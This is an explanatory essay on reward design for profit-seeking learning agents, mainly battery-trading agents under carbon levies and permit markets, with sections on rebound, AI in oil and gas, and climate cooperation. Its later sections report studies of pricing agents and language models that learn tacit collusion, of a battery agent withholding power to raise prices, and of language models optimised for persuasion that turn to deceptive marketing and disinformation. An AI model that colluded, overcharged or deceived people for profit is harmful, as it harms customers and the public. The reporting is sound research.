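The emissions weights in the previous sections appear only in one agent's reward. Nobody pays them, and the power plants and other traders behave as before. A government can instead charge the power plants a carbon levy, which changes the electricity price for everyone. The levy and the weight give a battery the same incentive for a single trade between two given plants, but their effects can differ greatly across a whole market.

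### The same incentive for one trade

In the earlier notation, a battery charges on plant *m* and displaces plant *n*. With no levy and an emissions weight of w, the agent's reward per MWh sold is its profit minus the penalty:

(c_n − c_m/η) − w(e_m/η − e_n)

Now remove the weight and charge both plants a levy of α per tonne. Their costs rise to c_m + αe_m and c_n + αe_n, and electricity prices rise with them. An agent rewarded only for profit then receives

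(c_n + αe_n) − (c_m + αe_m)/η

which rearranges to

(c_n − c_m/η) − α(e_m/η − e_n)

The two rewards are identical when w equals α. Operating costs would lower both by the same amount.

In the invented market of wind, coal and gas, charging on coal power and displacing gas earns €24.44 and adds 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per MWh sold. Putting an emissions weight of €30 a tonne in the reward lowers the agent's reward to €6.44 per MWh but leaves the owner's profit at €24.44, whereas a levy of €30 a tonne lowers the profit itself to €6.44. With either the weight or the levy, the agent stops making the trade at about €41 a tonne, where it breaks even.

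### Reordering the plants

The algebra holds the two plants fixed, but a levy can change which plant is marginal. The table shows the most profitable trade between the two fossil plants at each levy. It uses a battery with 90% efficiency and the earlier demand of 500 MW at night and 900 MW in the evening.

| Levy (€ per tonne) | Coal cost (€ per MWh) | Gas cost (€ per MWh) | Battery's trade | Profit per MWh sold | Change in emissions per MWh sold |
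|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | charge on coal, displace gas | €24.44 | +0.60 t |
| 30 | 77 | 92 | charge on coal, displace gas | €6.44 | +0.60 t |
| 50 | 95 | 100 | none | €0 | 0 t |
| 70 | 113 | 108 | none | €0 | 0 t |
| 100 | 140 | 120 | charge on gas, displace coal | €6.67 | −0.46 t |

When the carbon price is above €60 a tonne, coal power costs more than gas power, so the market operator calls on gas first. Emissions over the two hours fall from 620 tonnes to 470, even if the battery does nothing. A penalty in the battery's reward can't change which plants the operator calls on first, but it can stop the battery from buying coal power to resell, which avoids 5.4 tonnes for every 10 MWh the battery would have bought.

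The two methods also differ in who pays. At a levy of €100, the battery charges on gas at night, displaces coal in the evening and earns €6.67 per MWh sold. An agent with a private weight of €100, in a market without a levy, gets the same reward by trading at a loss. Coal still sets the night price and gas the evening price, so the agent has to buy at €80 in the evening and sell at €50 at night. The owner loses €38.89 per MWh sold, which the agent's reward offsets with a carbon credit that nobody pays to the owner.

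If one battery owner adds an emissions penalty to its agent's reward, rival batteries can undo part of the resulting cut in emissions. Suppose the gap between night and evening prices closes once batteries have sold 100 MWh, and two batteries that could each sell 80 MWh sell 50 each. If the penalty makes one battery stop trading, the other will sell 80 MWh. The first battery's emissions fall by 30 tonnes, but the second's rise by 18, so total emissions fall by only 12. A rival already trading at full capacity couldn't take over any of the trade, so none of the cut would be undone, at least until someone built another battery. The problem is probably worst in places such as California and Texas, where many batteries compete for the same price gaps. A carbon levy makes trading coal power less profitable for all of them.

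### Counting the carbon price once

If electricity prices already include a levy of α and the reward adds a weight of w, the agent acts as if a tonne cost α + w. A designer who wants the agent to count the full social cost of a tonne, S, should therefore add only the shortfall:

w = S − α

*EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a European Union permit price of €70 a tonne, which it describes as consistent with current levels. If a designer puts the damage at €150 a tonne, the reward should add a charge of €80 a tonne. Dupont and colleagues cite figures for damage in 2020 and permit prices in 2024 that imply a shortfall of about half the damage.

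Penalising emissions in the reward at the full €150 per tonne, on top of the levy, would make the agent too cautious. Suppose a trade saves €200 of fuel and adds one tonne of emissions, which causes €150 of damage. The trade is worth making because the saving exceeds the damage by €50. After the €70 levy, the battery earns €130 from it. An agent with an emissions weight of €80 per tonne therefore accepts the trade, but one with a weight of €150 rejects it because the penalty exceeds the earnings.

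The permit price also changes, partly because of politics. Argus Media's *Carbon* (2026) reports that the European Commission's review of the permit market, due on 17 July, had been a major influence on that market for months. *UK and EU agree 'landmark' deal to link carbon trading markets* (Holder, 2026) reports a November agreement to link the two systems from 2028. If the permit price rises to €100 and the emissions weight in the reward stays at €80, the agent acts as if emitting a tonne cost €180. If the agent takes the weight as an input, as the truck agent described earlier does, the operator can enter the new shortfall without retraining it.

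The subtraction is also correct only if the marginal plant pays the levy. If imports from a country without a levy set the price in some hours, the shortfall in those hours is the full social cost. The designer needs a separate weight for each hour, based on what the marginal plant pays.

### Extra cuts under a fixed number of permits

Adding the shortfall makes sense when the levy is a tax, because the agent's emissions cuts don't allow anyone else to emit more. In a permit market, the government fixes the number of permits, so other firms can use the ones the agent no longer needs, which can cancel the benefit.

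Suppose an agent declines a coal trade and so avoids 5.4 tonnes of emissions. The power companies then need 5.4 fewer permits, and a steelworks can buy them and emit the same amount. As long as the cap is binding, meaning that emitters use every permit, total emissions don't change, even though the battery's owner has given up profit. The permit price falls very slightly.

A strictly binding cap also offsets increases in emissions. If a battery makes coal plants emit more, the plants use up more permits, so other emitters have to emit less. Under such a cap, other European emitters would have offset the increases that Dupont and colleagues attribute to some kinds of Dutch storage in 2022.

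An owner who wants to cut emissions in such a market can buy a permit and never use it. At current prices, this cuts emissions by a tonne for about €70. An agent whose reward puts an extra weight of €80 per tonne on emissions may give up almost €80 of profit to avoid a tonne that someone else then emits.

Extra cuts can still last if the government has issued more permits than emitters need, if the rules cancel unused permits, or if lower permit prices make it politically easier to tighten the cap later. A designer with no reason to expect any of these can reasonably set the extra weight on CO2 to zero for plants under the cap. This reasoning doesn't apply to pollutants outside the permit market, such as nitrogen oxides.

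### How high a levy has to be

For a regulator who wants no storage trade to raise emissions, Dupont and colleagues derive the lowest levy that guarantees it. The levy has to exceed the largest value of

(ηc_n − c_m − c_s(1 + η)) / (e_m − ηe_n)

among all pairs of plants for which a trade is profitable without the levy and raises emissions. Each value is the break-even weight for one pair, including operating costs, so the levy has to exceed the highest break-even weight in the market. The invented market has only one harmful pair, and the answer is again €41. Like the range of emissions per trade, this levy doesn't depend on demand or the weather.

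The levy calculated from real plant data can be very high. Dupont and colleagues removed the EU permit price from Dutch plant costs and calculated the levy needed in its place. For storage without losses, the levy was at least €380 a tonne in 2019 and €3,902 in 2022. Hydrogen storage needed no levy in 2019 and €120 a tonne in 2022.

The highest levies are those needed to stop trades that do almost no harm. Suppose a lossless storage unit charges from a plant that costs €50 and emits 0.41 tonnes per MWh, and displaces one that costs €60 and emits 0.40 tonnes. Each MWh traded saves €10 and adds 0.01 tonnes, so stopping the trade takes a levy of €1,000 a tonne. If a tonne of emissions does €150 of damage, the added emissions do €1.50 of damage. A regulator who tolerates a small increase per trade can set a much lower levy, and I think that is the more sensible target.

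The formula also sets the levy high enough for the worst possible day. On 90% of days, a lithium-ion battery needed at most 54% of the calculated levy in 2019 and at most 28% in 2022.

Battery owners may benefit from a high carbon levy in the market, whereas a penalty in the reward can only reduce the profit of an agent that was already maximising it. In the Dutch simulation, storage profits stayed roughly flat or fell slightly at low levies, as harmful trades became unprofitable. They rose steadily once the levy passed about €10 a tonne in 2019 and €150 in 2022.

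A levy can't force every trade to cut emissions by a set amount. Suppose a regulator wants each trade to avoid at least 0.2 tonnes of emissions per MWh sold, and a battery makes a trade that avoids only 0.05. Raising the levy makes this trade more profitable, because the trade still cuts emissions. An emissions weight in the reward has the same limitation. Stopping such trades requires a rule or charge that applies directly to storage trades, or a filter on the agent's actions.

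### When a higher levy makes storage look worse

A carbon levy can lower a grid's emissions while also shrinking the reduction that an analyst attributes to storage. Suppose a battery in the invented market charges with 10 MWh of surplus wind energy at night and sells 9 MWh in the evening, when demand is 550 MW.

| | No levy | Levy of €70 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal plant in the evening | Coal | Gas |
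| Evening emissions without the battery | 225 t | 100 t |
| Evening emissions with the battery | 216.9 t | 96.4 t |
| Change attributed to the battery | −8.1 t | −3.6 t |

The battery trades exactly as before, but it now displaces gas because the levy has already removed coal from the grid. The battery's measured benefit and the grid's emissions both fall by more than half.

Dupont and colleagues found a similar effect in the Dutch data. In 2019, hydrogen storage had a lower emissions rate per MWh with no levy than with a €20 levy. They give two reasons. A levy makes more emissions-cutting trades profitable, but these may cut less than the existing ones, which reduces the average cut. It can also reorder the plants so that a harmful pair becomes marginal at usual levels of demand.

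In a model that schedules the grid by minimizing a weighted sum of costs and emissions, raising the price on emissions never increases total emissions. A regulator should therefore judge a levy by the grid's total emissions, not by the emissions attributed to batteries.

### Forbidding storage to raise emissions

Where a carbon price is politically impossible, a regulator can restrict storage directly, as Olsen and Kirschen propose in *Profitable Emissions-Reducing Energy Storage*. For each day, the grid operator first calculates emissions without storage, then schedules the plants and the storage together so that the day's emissions don't exceed that level.

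The study tested the rule on a standard test grid, using five typical days to represent a year. It compared three investors: a utility that minimises total costs, a company that maximises its profit, and a "philanthropic" investor that only has to recover its costs. With neither a carbon price nor the rule, storage raised annual emissions by 2.3% to 3.1%, depending on the investor. The storage saved 81% of the renewable power that the grid would have wasted, but coal generation rose by 7% and gas generation fell by 10%.

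The rule brought emissions below their level without storage, because it stopped storage from raising emissions on some days while still letting it cut them on others. It also made storage less valuable, and the profit-maximising company built 45 MW less on average. A daily rule can sometimes raise annual emissions in this way, because if it leads an investor to build less storage, the grid loses some of the cuts on days when storage lowers emissions.

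With a carbon price, the rule reduced emissions by an average of only 0.2% for the profit-maximising company and made no significant difference for the other two. When renewables supplied 46% of the energy instead of 30%, storage cut emissions slightly even without a carbon price. The rule reduced them by about another 3%, because storage still raised emissions on some days.

A battery's owner can't copy this rule exactly in a reward, because the operator can meet the limit by changing which power plants run, but the owner controls only the battery.

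### Which market the battery trades in

Market rules can change a battery's emissions without putting a price on them. In *The role of electricity market design for energy storage in cost-efficient decarbonization*, Qin, Xu and colleagues (2023) simulated batteries on a New England test grid with 76 generators. The batteries could trade in the day-ahead market, in the real-time market that corrects the schedule on the day, or in both.

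Day-ahead trading reduced emissions more than real-time trading, because the operator could plan around the batteries and start fewer fossil plants. Real-time trading did more to lower costs, since batteries could respond in place of expensive plants that run only at peaks when wind output differed from the forecast. Batteries that traded in both markets had the lowest emissions in most cases.

The best mix had some storage trading in both markets and the rest only in real time. With a lot of wind and 5,000 MW of storage, consumers paid $32.85 per MWh when 83% of the storage traded in both markets. When all of it did, they paid $49.95 and emissions were 3% higher.

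Small storage fleets earned about twice as much in the real-time market as in the day-ahead market, and trading in both earned less than trading only in real time. A profit-only agent that could choose its market would therefore tend to avoid the day-ahead market, where storage cuts emissions most. Qin and colleagues cite signs of this in California, where some battery owners submit unreasonably high day-ahead bids so that the operator won't schedule their batteries.

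With little wind power, storage raised emissions whichever market it used. Qin and colleagues attribute this to energy losses, since the batteries charged mostly on fossil power. Every coal plant in the model was also cheaper than every gas plant, so some trades probably replaced gas with coal. The choice of market couldn't make up for the lack of a carbon price or clean power to store.

### Power companies as learning agents

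Over several years, a levy also affects which plants companies build. In *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*, Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2025) studied this by using reinforcement learning to train 8, 16 or 32 simulated power companies at once in a simplified Italian market running from 2020 to 2040. Each company's reward was its profit minus its investment costs, discounted at 8% a year. The companies chose what to build, and their plants always bid their true running costs, including a carbon tax that rose to about €150 a tonne.

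The researchers tried four market designs. In one, companies earned money only from selling electricity. The others added auctions that guarantee renewable plants a fixed price, payments for having capacity available, or both.

In the energy-only market, emissions did not fall significantly by 2040 beyond the effects of plant closures and cheap solar power, regardless of how many companies competed. The other three market designs cut emissions substantially. A higher carbon tax also led to more offshore wind and notably lower emissions.

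Early in training the companies built too much and lost money, then they learned to cut investment until only very safe projects remained. Established companies in the energy-only market earned returns of 15% with 8 competitors and 10.6% with 32, above the 8% discount rate. In a fully competitive market, new investment would have pushed returns down towards 8%. A levy gives companies an incentive to build clean plants, but those with market power may still leave some unbuilt.

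Part of this result may come from the training method. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled into tacit collusion because they explored too little, and that limits on yearly investment also kept returns high. When they repeated the training, prices and emissions stayed much the same, but the mix of technologies varied.

### Taking the carbon price out of Italian bids

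Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study the reverse policy. Italy's *Decreto Bollette* proposes to compensate gas plants for their carbon permits, so that their bids no longer include the permit price. Consumers would then pay for the permits through a separate charge on their bills.

The researchers trained 16 agents as power companies and one as a policymaker. The policymaker's reward combined system costs with emissions weighted by the carbon price, and it could set targets for auctions of renewable power and storage. The permit price rose from €70 in 2025 to €150 in 2040. The table shows how removing the permit price from gas plants' bids changed the results, averaged over 1,000 simulations of each case.

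| Support for clean investment | System cost, 2025–2040 | Emissions, 2025–2040 | Emissions in the final years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity payments only | −11.9% | +56.9% | +98.8% |
| Auctions for up to 60% renewables | −10.7% | +35.1% | +45.3% |
| Auctions for up to 80% renewables | −8.8% | +24.6% | +33.6% |
| Auctions for up to 120% renewables | −10.6% | +8.2% | +15.6% |

Renewable percentages are shares of average demand. With only capacity payments, the cost saving shrank from 15% in the early years to 7.6% in the final ones, while emissions almost doubled. Lower electricity prices made clean plants less profitable, so companies built 4.7 GW of solar a year at their own risk instead of 7.6 GW, and stopped building eight-hour batteries. The grid then burned more gas, and consumers paid for the extra permits.

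Emissions rose even when the policymaker could hold auctions and its reward still included a carbon price. The policymaker could replace much of the missing investment, but only by holding large auctions year after year.

Restoring the carbon price after a few years didn't reverse the extra emissions. Costs rose at least as high as in the case where the price stayed in place, because companies had delayed their investments. Raising the permit price while gas plants were exempt increased costs without reducing emissions.

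These figures cover only Italy's power sector. The simulation fixes the permit price in advance, but under a binding EU cap, extra Italian emissions would raise that price and force cuts elsewhere. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues expect the policy would then cost more. They also leave out cross-border trade, so they may underestimate how much more gas Italy would burn.

The decree would also change the right reward for an Italian battery. In hours when an exempt gas plant sets the electricity price, that price would contain no carbon charge. For those hours, the designer would have to add the permit price back to the reward, along with any amount by which the permit price falls short of the social cost of carbon.

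## Where profit-seeking agents harm others

A carbon levy makes a battery's owner pay for one kind of harm. Agents in other markets can harm people in ways that no levy covers, such as overcharging or misleading customers. Seeking profit still limits a harm if the agent pays for an input that causes it, if prices happen to move with it, or if a rule makes someone pay for it. This limit is strongest where an agent saves energy that its owner buys.

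### Saving energy that the owner pays for

A data centre operator pays for the electricity used for cooling, and generating most of that electricity emits CO2. Rewarding an agent for lowering the bill therefore indirectly rewards it for cutting emissions, even though the people who benefit from the cut don't pay for it. Google reported in 2016 that its DeepMind machine-learning system had reduced the energy its data centres used for cooling by 40% (cited in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*).

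The figure comes from the company and covers only cooling. If a centre uses 100 units of energy for computing, 10 for cooling and 10 for everything else, a 40% cut in cooling saves 4 of 120 units, or 3.3%. The effect on emissions also depends on when the agent uses less power. An agent that uses less all day will almost always lower emissions, but one that lowers the bill by chilling water at night, when power is cheap, may, like the battery, be buying coal power.

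Companies also pass up some profitable emissions cuts. Natural gas is mostly methane, a strong greenhouse gas, so a leak adds to emissions and wastes gas the company could sell. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that fossil-fuel producers could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of methane at no net cost, because the gas is worth more than the equipment needed to capture it. That is roughly 29% of fossil-fuel methane emissions, by the agency's figures. The companies may have had investments with higher returns, or the people who could fix the leaks may not have owned the gas. An agent that controls pumps and valves has a further problem because it can't decide to buy a leak detector.

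### Cheaper production and rebound

Saving a paid input lowers emissions per unit of output, but it also makes output cheaper, and a company that can produce more cheaply may produce more. This is the rebound effect. If emissions per unit fall by a share s and output rises by a share g, total emissions are multiplied by

(1 − s)(1 + g)

Total emissions fall only if the fractional rise in output, g, is smaller than s/(1 − s), where s is the fractional cut in emissions per unit of output. In the earlier example of a gas plant whose efficiency rises from 50% to 52%, emissions per MWh fall by 3.8%, and a 4% rise in output cancels the saving.

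Whether output rises that much depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. If fuel were the plant's only cost and the plant passed on the full saving, the price would fall by 3.8%, and sales would have to grow by about 1% for each 1% drop in price. If fuel were half the cost, the price would fall by only 1.9%, and buyers would have to respond about twice as strongly. A plant that is one of many may also take the extra sales from a dirtier rival, in which case its higher output is good for the climate.

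Rebound can also happen outside the industry that made the saving, because people spend the money they save on other things that cause emissions. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that without climate policies, both kinds of rebound are likely to erode or reverse the emissions savings from AI. According to MIT Sloan's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, AI and data centres cause roughly 0.5% of global CO2 emissions today. But if AI makes the world economy grow even slightly faster, the extra activity could add much more to future warming than those emissions do. According to an MIT Sloan press release (2026), the world could still hold warming below 2°C with a meaningful carbon price, incentives for efficiency and renewables, and honest disclosure of AI's full impact.

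### Oil and gas

Rebound does the most damage where the product itself pollutes. An oil company that drills more cheaply keeps the savings, but most of the CO2 is emitted when customers burn the oil, and everyone bears the damage. Spending less on rigs and labour doesn't make a barrel any cleaner.

Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev (2026) estimated the size of this effect in the journal *npj Climate Action*. They collected forecasts of how much AI will help fossil-fuel and renewable-energy producers and converted them into "productivity shocks", changes in how much an industry can produce from the same inputs. They fed 64 combinations into a model of the world economy, which calculated the resulting prices, demand and investment. According to Inside Climate News, AI adoption ranged from none to heavy, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the International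 Energy Agency's projections for 2035.

The table gives the change in annual CO2 emissions, as reported in *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*.

| Case | Change in emissions (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| AI helps fossil-fuel producers only | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| AI helps fossil and renewable producers at a similar pace | +0.47 to +1.8 |
| With a carbon price of $80 a tonne | about +0.7 |
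| With a carbon price of $308 a tonne | about +0.1 |

The upper figure of 1.8 billion tonnes is 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. To keep emissions level, renewable productivity would have to rise by 4% to 5% for each 1% gain in fossil productivity, partly because fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's primary energy. Oil companies can also benefit faster because they can use AI on the fields they already have, while even a better-run renewables industry has to build new plants and grid connections.

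Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* reports that the extra emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) applies a similar ratio to the net increase, but the ratio fits only the first row, 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes. Dividing 0.6 by 3.3 or 2.4 by 13.3 gives 0.18 billion tonnes for data centres, and the net increase is about 2.6 to 10 times that.

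The carbon-price results presumably come from comparing a world with AI to one without it at the same carbon price, so they don't show that the price fails to lower emissions. A binding cap on the permits for all these fuels would have prevented the increase.

Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in the scenarios where AI gave fossil-fuel producers no productivity gain. Since emissions break even when renewables gain four times as much as oil and gas, the scenarios evidently didn't include one in which renewables gained five times as much. Critics think such a lead is possible. Roberts (2026), in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, asks Alpine and Chepeliev whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables. The model leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, who advised the study, told Axios that he didn't know how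 anyone would anticipate and model them. The model also leaves out methane and data centres' own emissions.

The inputs are uncertain too. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of new American wells by roughly 30%, while the International Energy Agency expects savings of about 10% on deepwater projects. Will and Holly Alpine left Microsoft and founded a campaign against such uses of AI, so they have an interest in a high figure. The American Petroleum Institute, which has the opposite interest, replied that its industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions. That could be true of emissions at the wells even if emissions from burning the fuel rise.

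By contrast, LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports an estimate by the Grantham Research Institute and Systemiq that AI could cut emissions from power, transport and food by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. The two results don't directly conflict, because the LSE figure assumes that people apply AI effectively and accounts for the electricity AI uses but not the extra oil it helps to produce. It therefore remains unclear whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall. The effect within oil and gas is hard to dispute, since cheaper extraction leads to more extraction unless something limits demand.

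A designer could add a carbon penalty to a drilling agent's reward, but it would miss most of the damage if it counted only emissions at the well. Burning a barrel of oil emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2, so at a weight of €50 a tonne the penalty should be about €20 a barrel. It could be lower if other producers would supply some of that oil anyway. Roberts similarly asks whether other suppliers would step in if Microsoft stopped selling AI to oil companies.

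### Pricing agents that keep prices high

An agent that sets prices can profit by harming its customers, since it earns whatever they overpay. Competition normally limits this, because a rival can win the customers by charging less, but learning agents can find ways to avoid competing.

The test market in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) shows what is at stake. Two firms sell the same product, which costs €1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of potential customers is

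e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The table applies this formula to 1,000 potential customers in each round.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47 | €223 | €223 |
| Both charge €1.93 | €337 | €337 |
| First firm charges €1.66, second charges €1.93 | €412 | €201 |

At €1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest at €1.93, where 730 people buy instead of 943 and each pays 46 cents more. But at that price, each firm could earn another €75 in that round by undercutting the other. If the firms set prices only once, both would undercut, and the price would fall to €1.47.

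Undercutting can lose money when the firms compete repeatedly. If the rival answers a price cut by charging the competitive price for one round, the firm that undercut loses €114 in that round, which is more than it gained. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained Q-learning agents in a repeated market of this kind. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and each agent's reward was its own profit. They learned to charge high prices and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually returning to the high price. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cites the experiment as the standard case of independent algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

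High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. An agent that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable, and two such agents can keep prices high without any threat of retaliation. To tell the cases apart, a tester can force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds. If it doesn't respond, more training would probably bring prices down. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ. The agents of Calvano and colleagues also needed very many rounds in an unchanging market to learn to collude, and few real sellers have those conditions.

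Language models avoid that delay because they start with some knowledge of business. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models could keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. It is still unclear how much of this comes from the prompt. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), different models run four competing firms. The prompt asks each to maximise long-run profit and does not mention undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies. Each model sees the last 20 rounds and a note of its own, so any coordination has to come from prior knowledge and observation. The prompt in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, by contrast, warns the agent against always undercutting and mentions price wars, so high prices under that prompt would be weaker evidence of collusion.

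Low prices also need checking, since a model may fail to collude only because it is bad at arithmetic. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes a test in which one model prices two products to maximise their joint profit. A model that can't find the most profitable prices in this test wouldn't find them in competition either.

A plain instruction can help prevent collusion, though an owner who benefits from high prices has little reason to add it. *Position* (2026) told pricing agents to maximise profit and avoid collusion. The average price was 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price in the table, and the average profit gain was 0.000, with a margin of 0.041. The paper still argues that reasoning agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions.

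### A battery that holds back power

A large battery can raise prices without any rival's help. For example, the three-plant market from the first section has 300 MW of free wind, 400 MW of coal at €50 and 300 MW of gas at €80. Evening demand is 900 MW for one hour, and the battery can deliver 250 MWh that it stored from surplus wind at no cost.

| | Battery sells 250 MWh | Battery sells 190 MWh |
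|---|---|---|
| Marginal plant | Coal | Gas |
| Price per MWh | €50 | €80 |
| Battery's revenue | €12,500 | €15,200 |
| Total paid by buyers | €45,000 | €72,000 |
| Emissions | 315 t | 364 t |

The battery holds back 60 MWh, which keeps the gas plant running and the price at €80. Its owner gains €2,700, buyers pay €27,000 more, and emissions rise by 49 tonnes. Most of the extra money goes to the other generators. Sioshansi found that merchant owners underuse storage, and this is an extreme case.

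If the reward counts emissions across the whole market, an emissions weight above about €55 a tonne would make the agent sell everything in this example, but only because holding energy back happens to raise emissions here. Had the battery charged on coal, the agent would have reduced emissions by holding energy back while still overcharging buyers, and the emissions term would have encouraged this. Overcharging is a separate harm and needs its own limit, such as a rule that the battery must offer all its stored energy when the price exceeds a set level.

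An agent trained on recorded prices can't learn to profit by moving prices, because its sales never change them. In a simulator where its sales affect prices, or in a real market where it keeps learning, an agent can find this strategy by chance and repeat it.

If two agents each ran a 125 MWh battery, neither would withhold energy alone. If one sold all its energy, the other would have to sell only 65 MWh to keep the same total of 190 MWh, and would earn €5,200 instead of the €6,250 it would earn by selling everything. If each sold 95 MWh, both would earn €7,600. Agents that meet in the same market every evening could learn to both withhold energy, the way pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

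### Countries that share an atmosphere

Emissions raise a similar problem among countries, but here cooperation benefits everyone else. A country pays the full cost of cutting a tonne but avoids only its own share of the damage. If a tonne does $150 of damage spread evenly over four countries, each has a reason to make only those cuts that cost less than $37.50 per tonne. Several groups have trained reinforcement-learning agents to act as countries to see whether they overcome this problem.

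*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) uses a simple model with a shared stock of carbon in the air. Each year, a country can carry on as before, halve its economic growth, halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil energy, or make both changes. A run succeeds if the world reaches a state with no excess carbon and growing output, without first crossing a limit on carbon or poverty.

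When all the countries were rewarded for staying far from both limits, groups of six and eight succeeded in 90% to 94% of runs, though each figure comes from only two training runs. When one country was instead rewarded for its own economic output, groups succeeded much less often, and when one was rewarded for adding carbon, the others could not make up for it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues concede that the carbon-seeking country is unrealistic and included it as an extreme.

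The output-seeking countries are closer to a profit-seeking firm, and they sometimes succeeded. In this model, carbon damages a country's own economy, so a country that seeks output has some reason to cut emissions. The researchers then weakened that link by shielding one country's economy from climate damage. That country earned more reward, but the share of successful runs fell, even though both countries still had the cooperative reward. The shielded country behaved much like one that sought only output, so part of the cooperation that seemed to come from the reward had depended on the country suffering climate damage itself.

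Agreements can partly replace that missing link. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave each country a reward equal to the negative sum of its climate damage, policy costs and prevention costs, and countries could not negotiate. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, added negotiation for four identical countries over 70 years. Each year the countries propose promises to one another, accept or reject them, and then choose their actions. A country that does less than it promised on methane is penalized. The table shows the range over three runs with medium climate damage. Rewards are negative because they count costs, so values closer to zero are better.

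| Penalty for a broken promise | Total reward, excluding penalties | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Without a penalty, the countries did worse than a fixed plan of equal effort, which scored −87.12. A separate test showed why. When one country did less than the plan required, its own reward rose from −21.78 to −21.69, but each other country's reward fell to −21.87. With a low penalty, the countries beat the plan but broke 5 to 15 of 69 promises. A medium penalty stopped them from breaking promises.

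Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that a high penalty discourages ambitious promises, and countries did accept less effort, at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. But peak warming stayed as low as with the milder penalties, and the best of the three runs scored almost as well. The result is therefore a reason to test for unambitious promises, but it is not strong evidence that high penalties harm the climate.

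A designer can also remove the conflict by giving every agent the same reward. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) does this for 12 world regions. Every region received the same two scores, the world's total economic output and the reciprocal of the global temperature rise. No region could gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, because it had no score of its own. Training produced 22 policies on the Pareto front, and one of them slightly beat the solution of an established climate-economy model on both output and temperature. Biswas and colleagues call the shared reward a simplification, since real countries are likely to put their own interests first. The results therefore can't show that countries with separate interests would achieve what these regions did with a shared reward.

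The temperature score also falls less with each further degree of warming. It drops by 0.17 from 2°C to 3°C, but by only 0.08 from 3°C to 4°C. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues instead assume that damage grows with the fourth power of warming, so the step from 3°C to 4°C does 2.7 times as much damage as the step from 2°C to 3°C. Biswas and colleagues also count climate damage in economic output, which partly makes up for the score's smaller penalty at higher temperatures. Warming still reaches about 3.5°C by 2300 under the compromise policy they highlight.

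### Travel time against emissions

A city can shorten everyone's journeys by paying drivers to take different routes. It might also expect lower CO2 emissions, because idling and stop-and-go traffic waste fuel. In *Learning to Incentivise*, Pardo-González, Vosough and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation of Kamppi, a busy district in central Helsinki. For each of 1,100 origin-destination pairs, a Q-learning agent chose which route to subsidise, if any, and measured the results in minutes of travel time.

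With an unlimited budget, agents that minimised travel time reduced total travel time by 16%, and agents that minimised emissions reduced CO2 by 9%. Cutting emissions increased travel time, in some cases above its level without any subsidies. It is less clear whether cutting travel time increases emissions. The paper's abstract says it does, but its results section reports emissions below the baseline at every budget. The two statements agree only if "increases" means relative to the lowest emissions the agents could achieve.

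On that reading, saving time only sometimes cuts emissions. Removing a traffic jam reduces both travel time and emissions, but a detour on an empty road saves other drivers' time while burning more fuel. Agents that gave both objectives equal weight and had an unlimited budget beat the baseline on both. With a small budget, emissions still fell but travel time was slightly worse, so Pardo-González and colleagues suggest giving time more weight when the budget is small. The simulated drivers always take the subsidised route. Real drivers may refuse, which would reduce the savings.

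### Language models that sell

A sales agent is rewarded when a customer buys, and a false claim can lead to a sale as well as a true one. When the claim is false, the buyer bears the loss. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings and measured what else changed.

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
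|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

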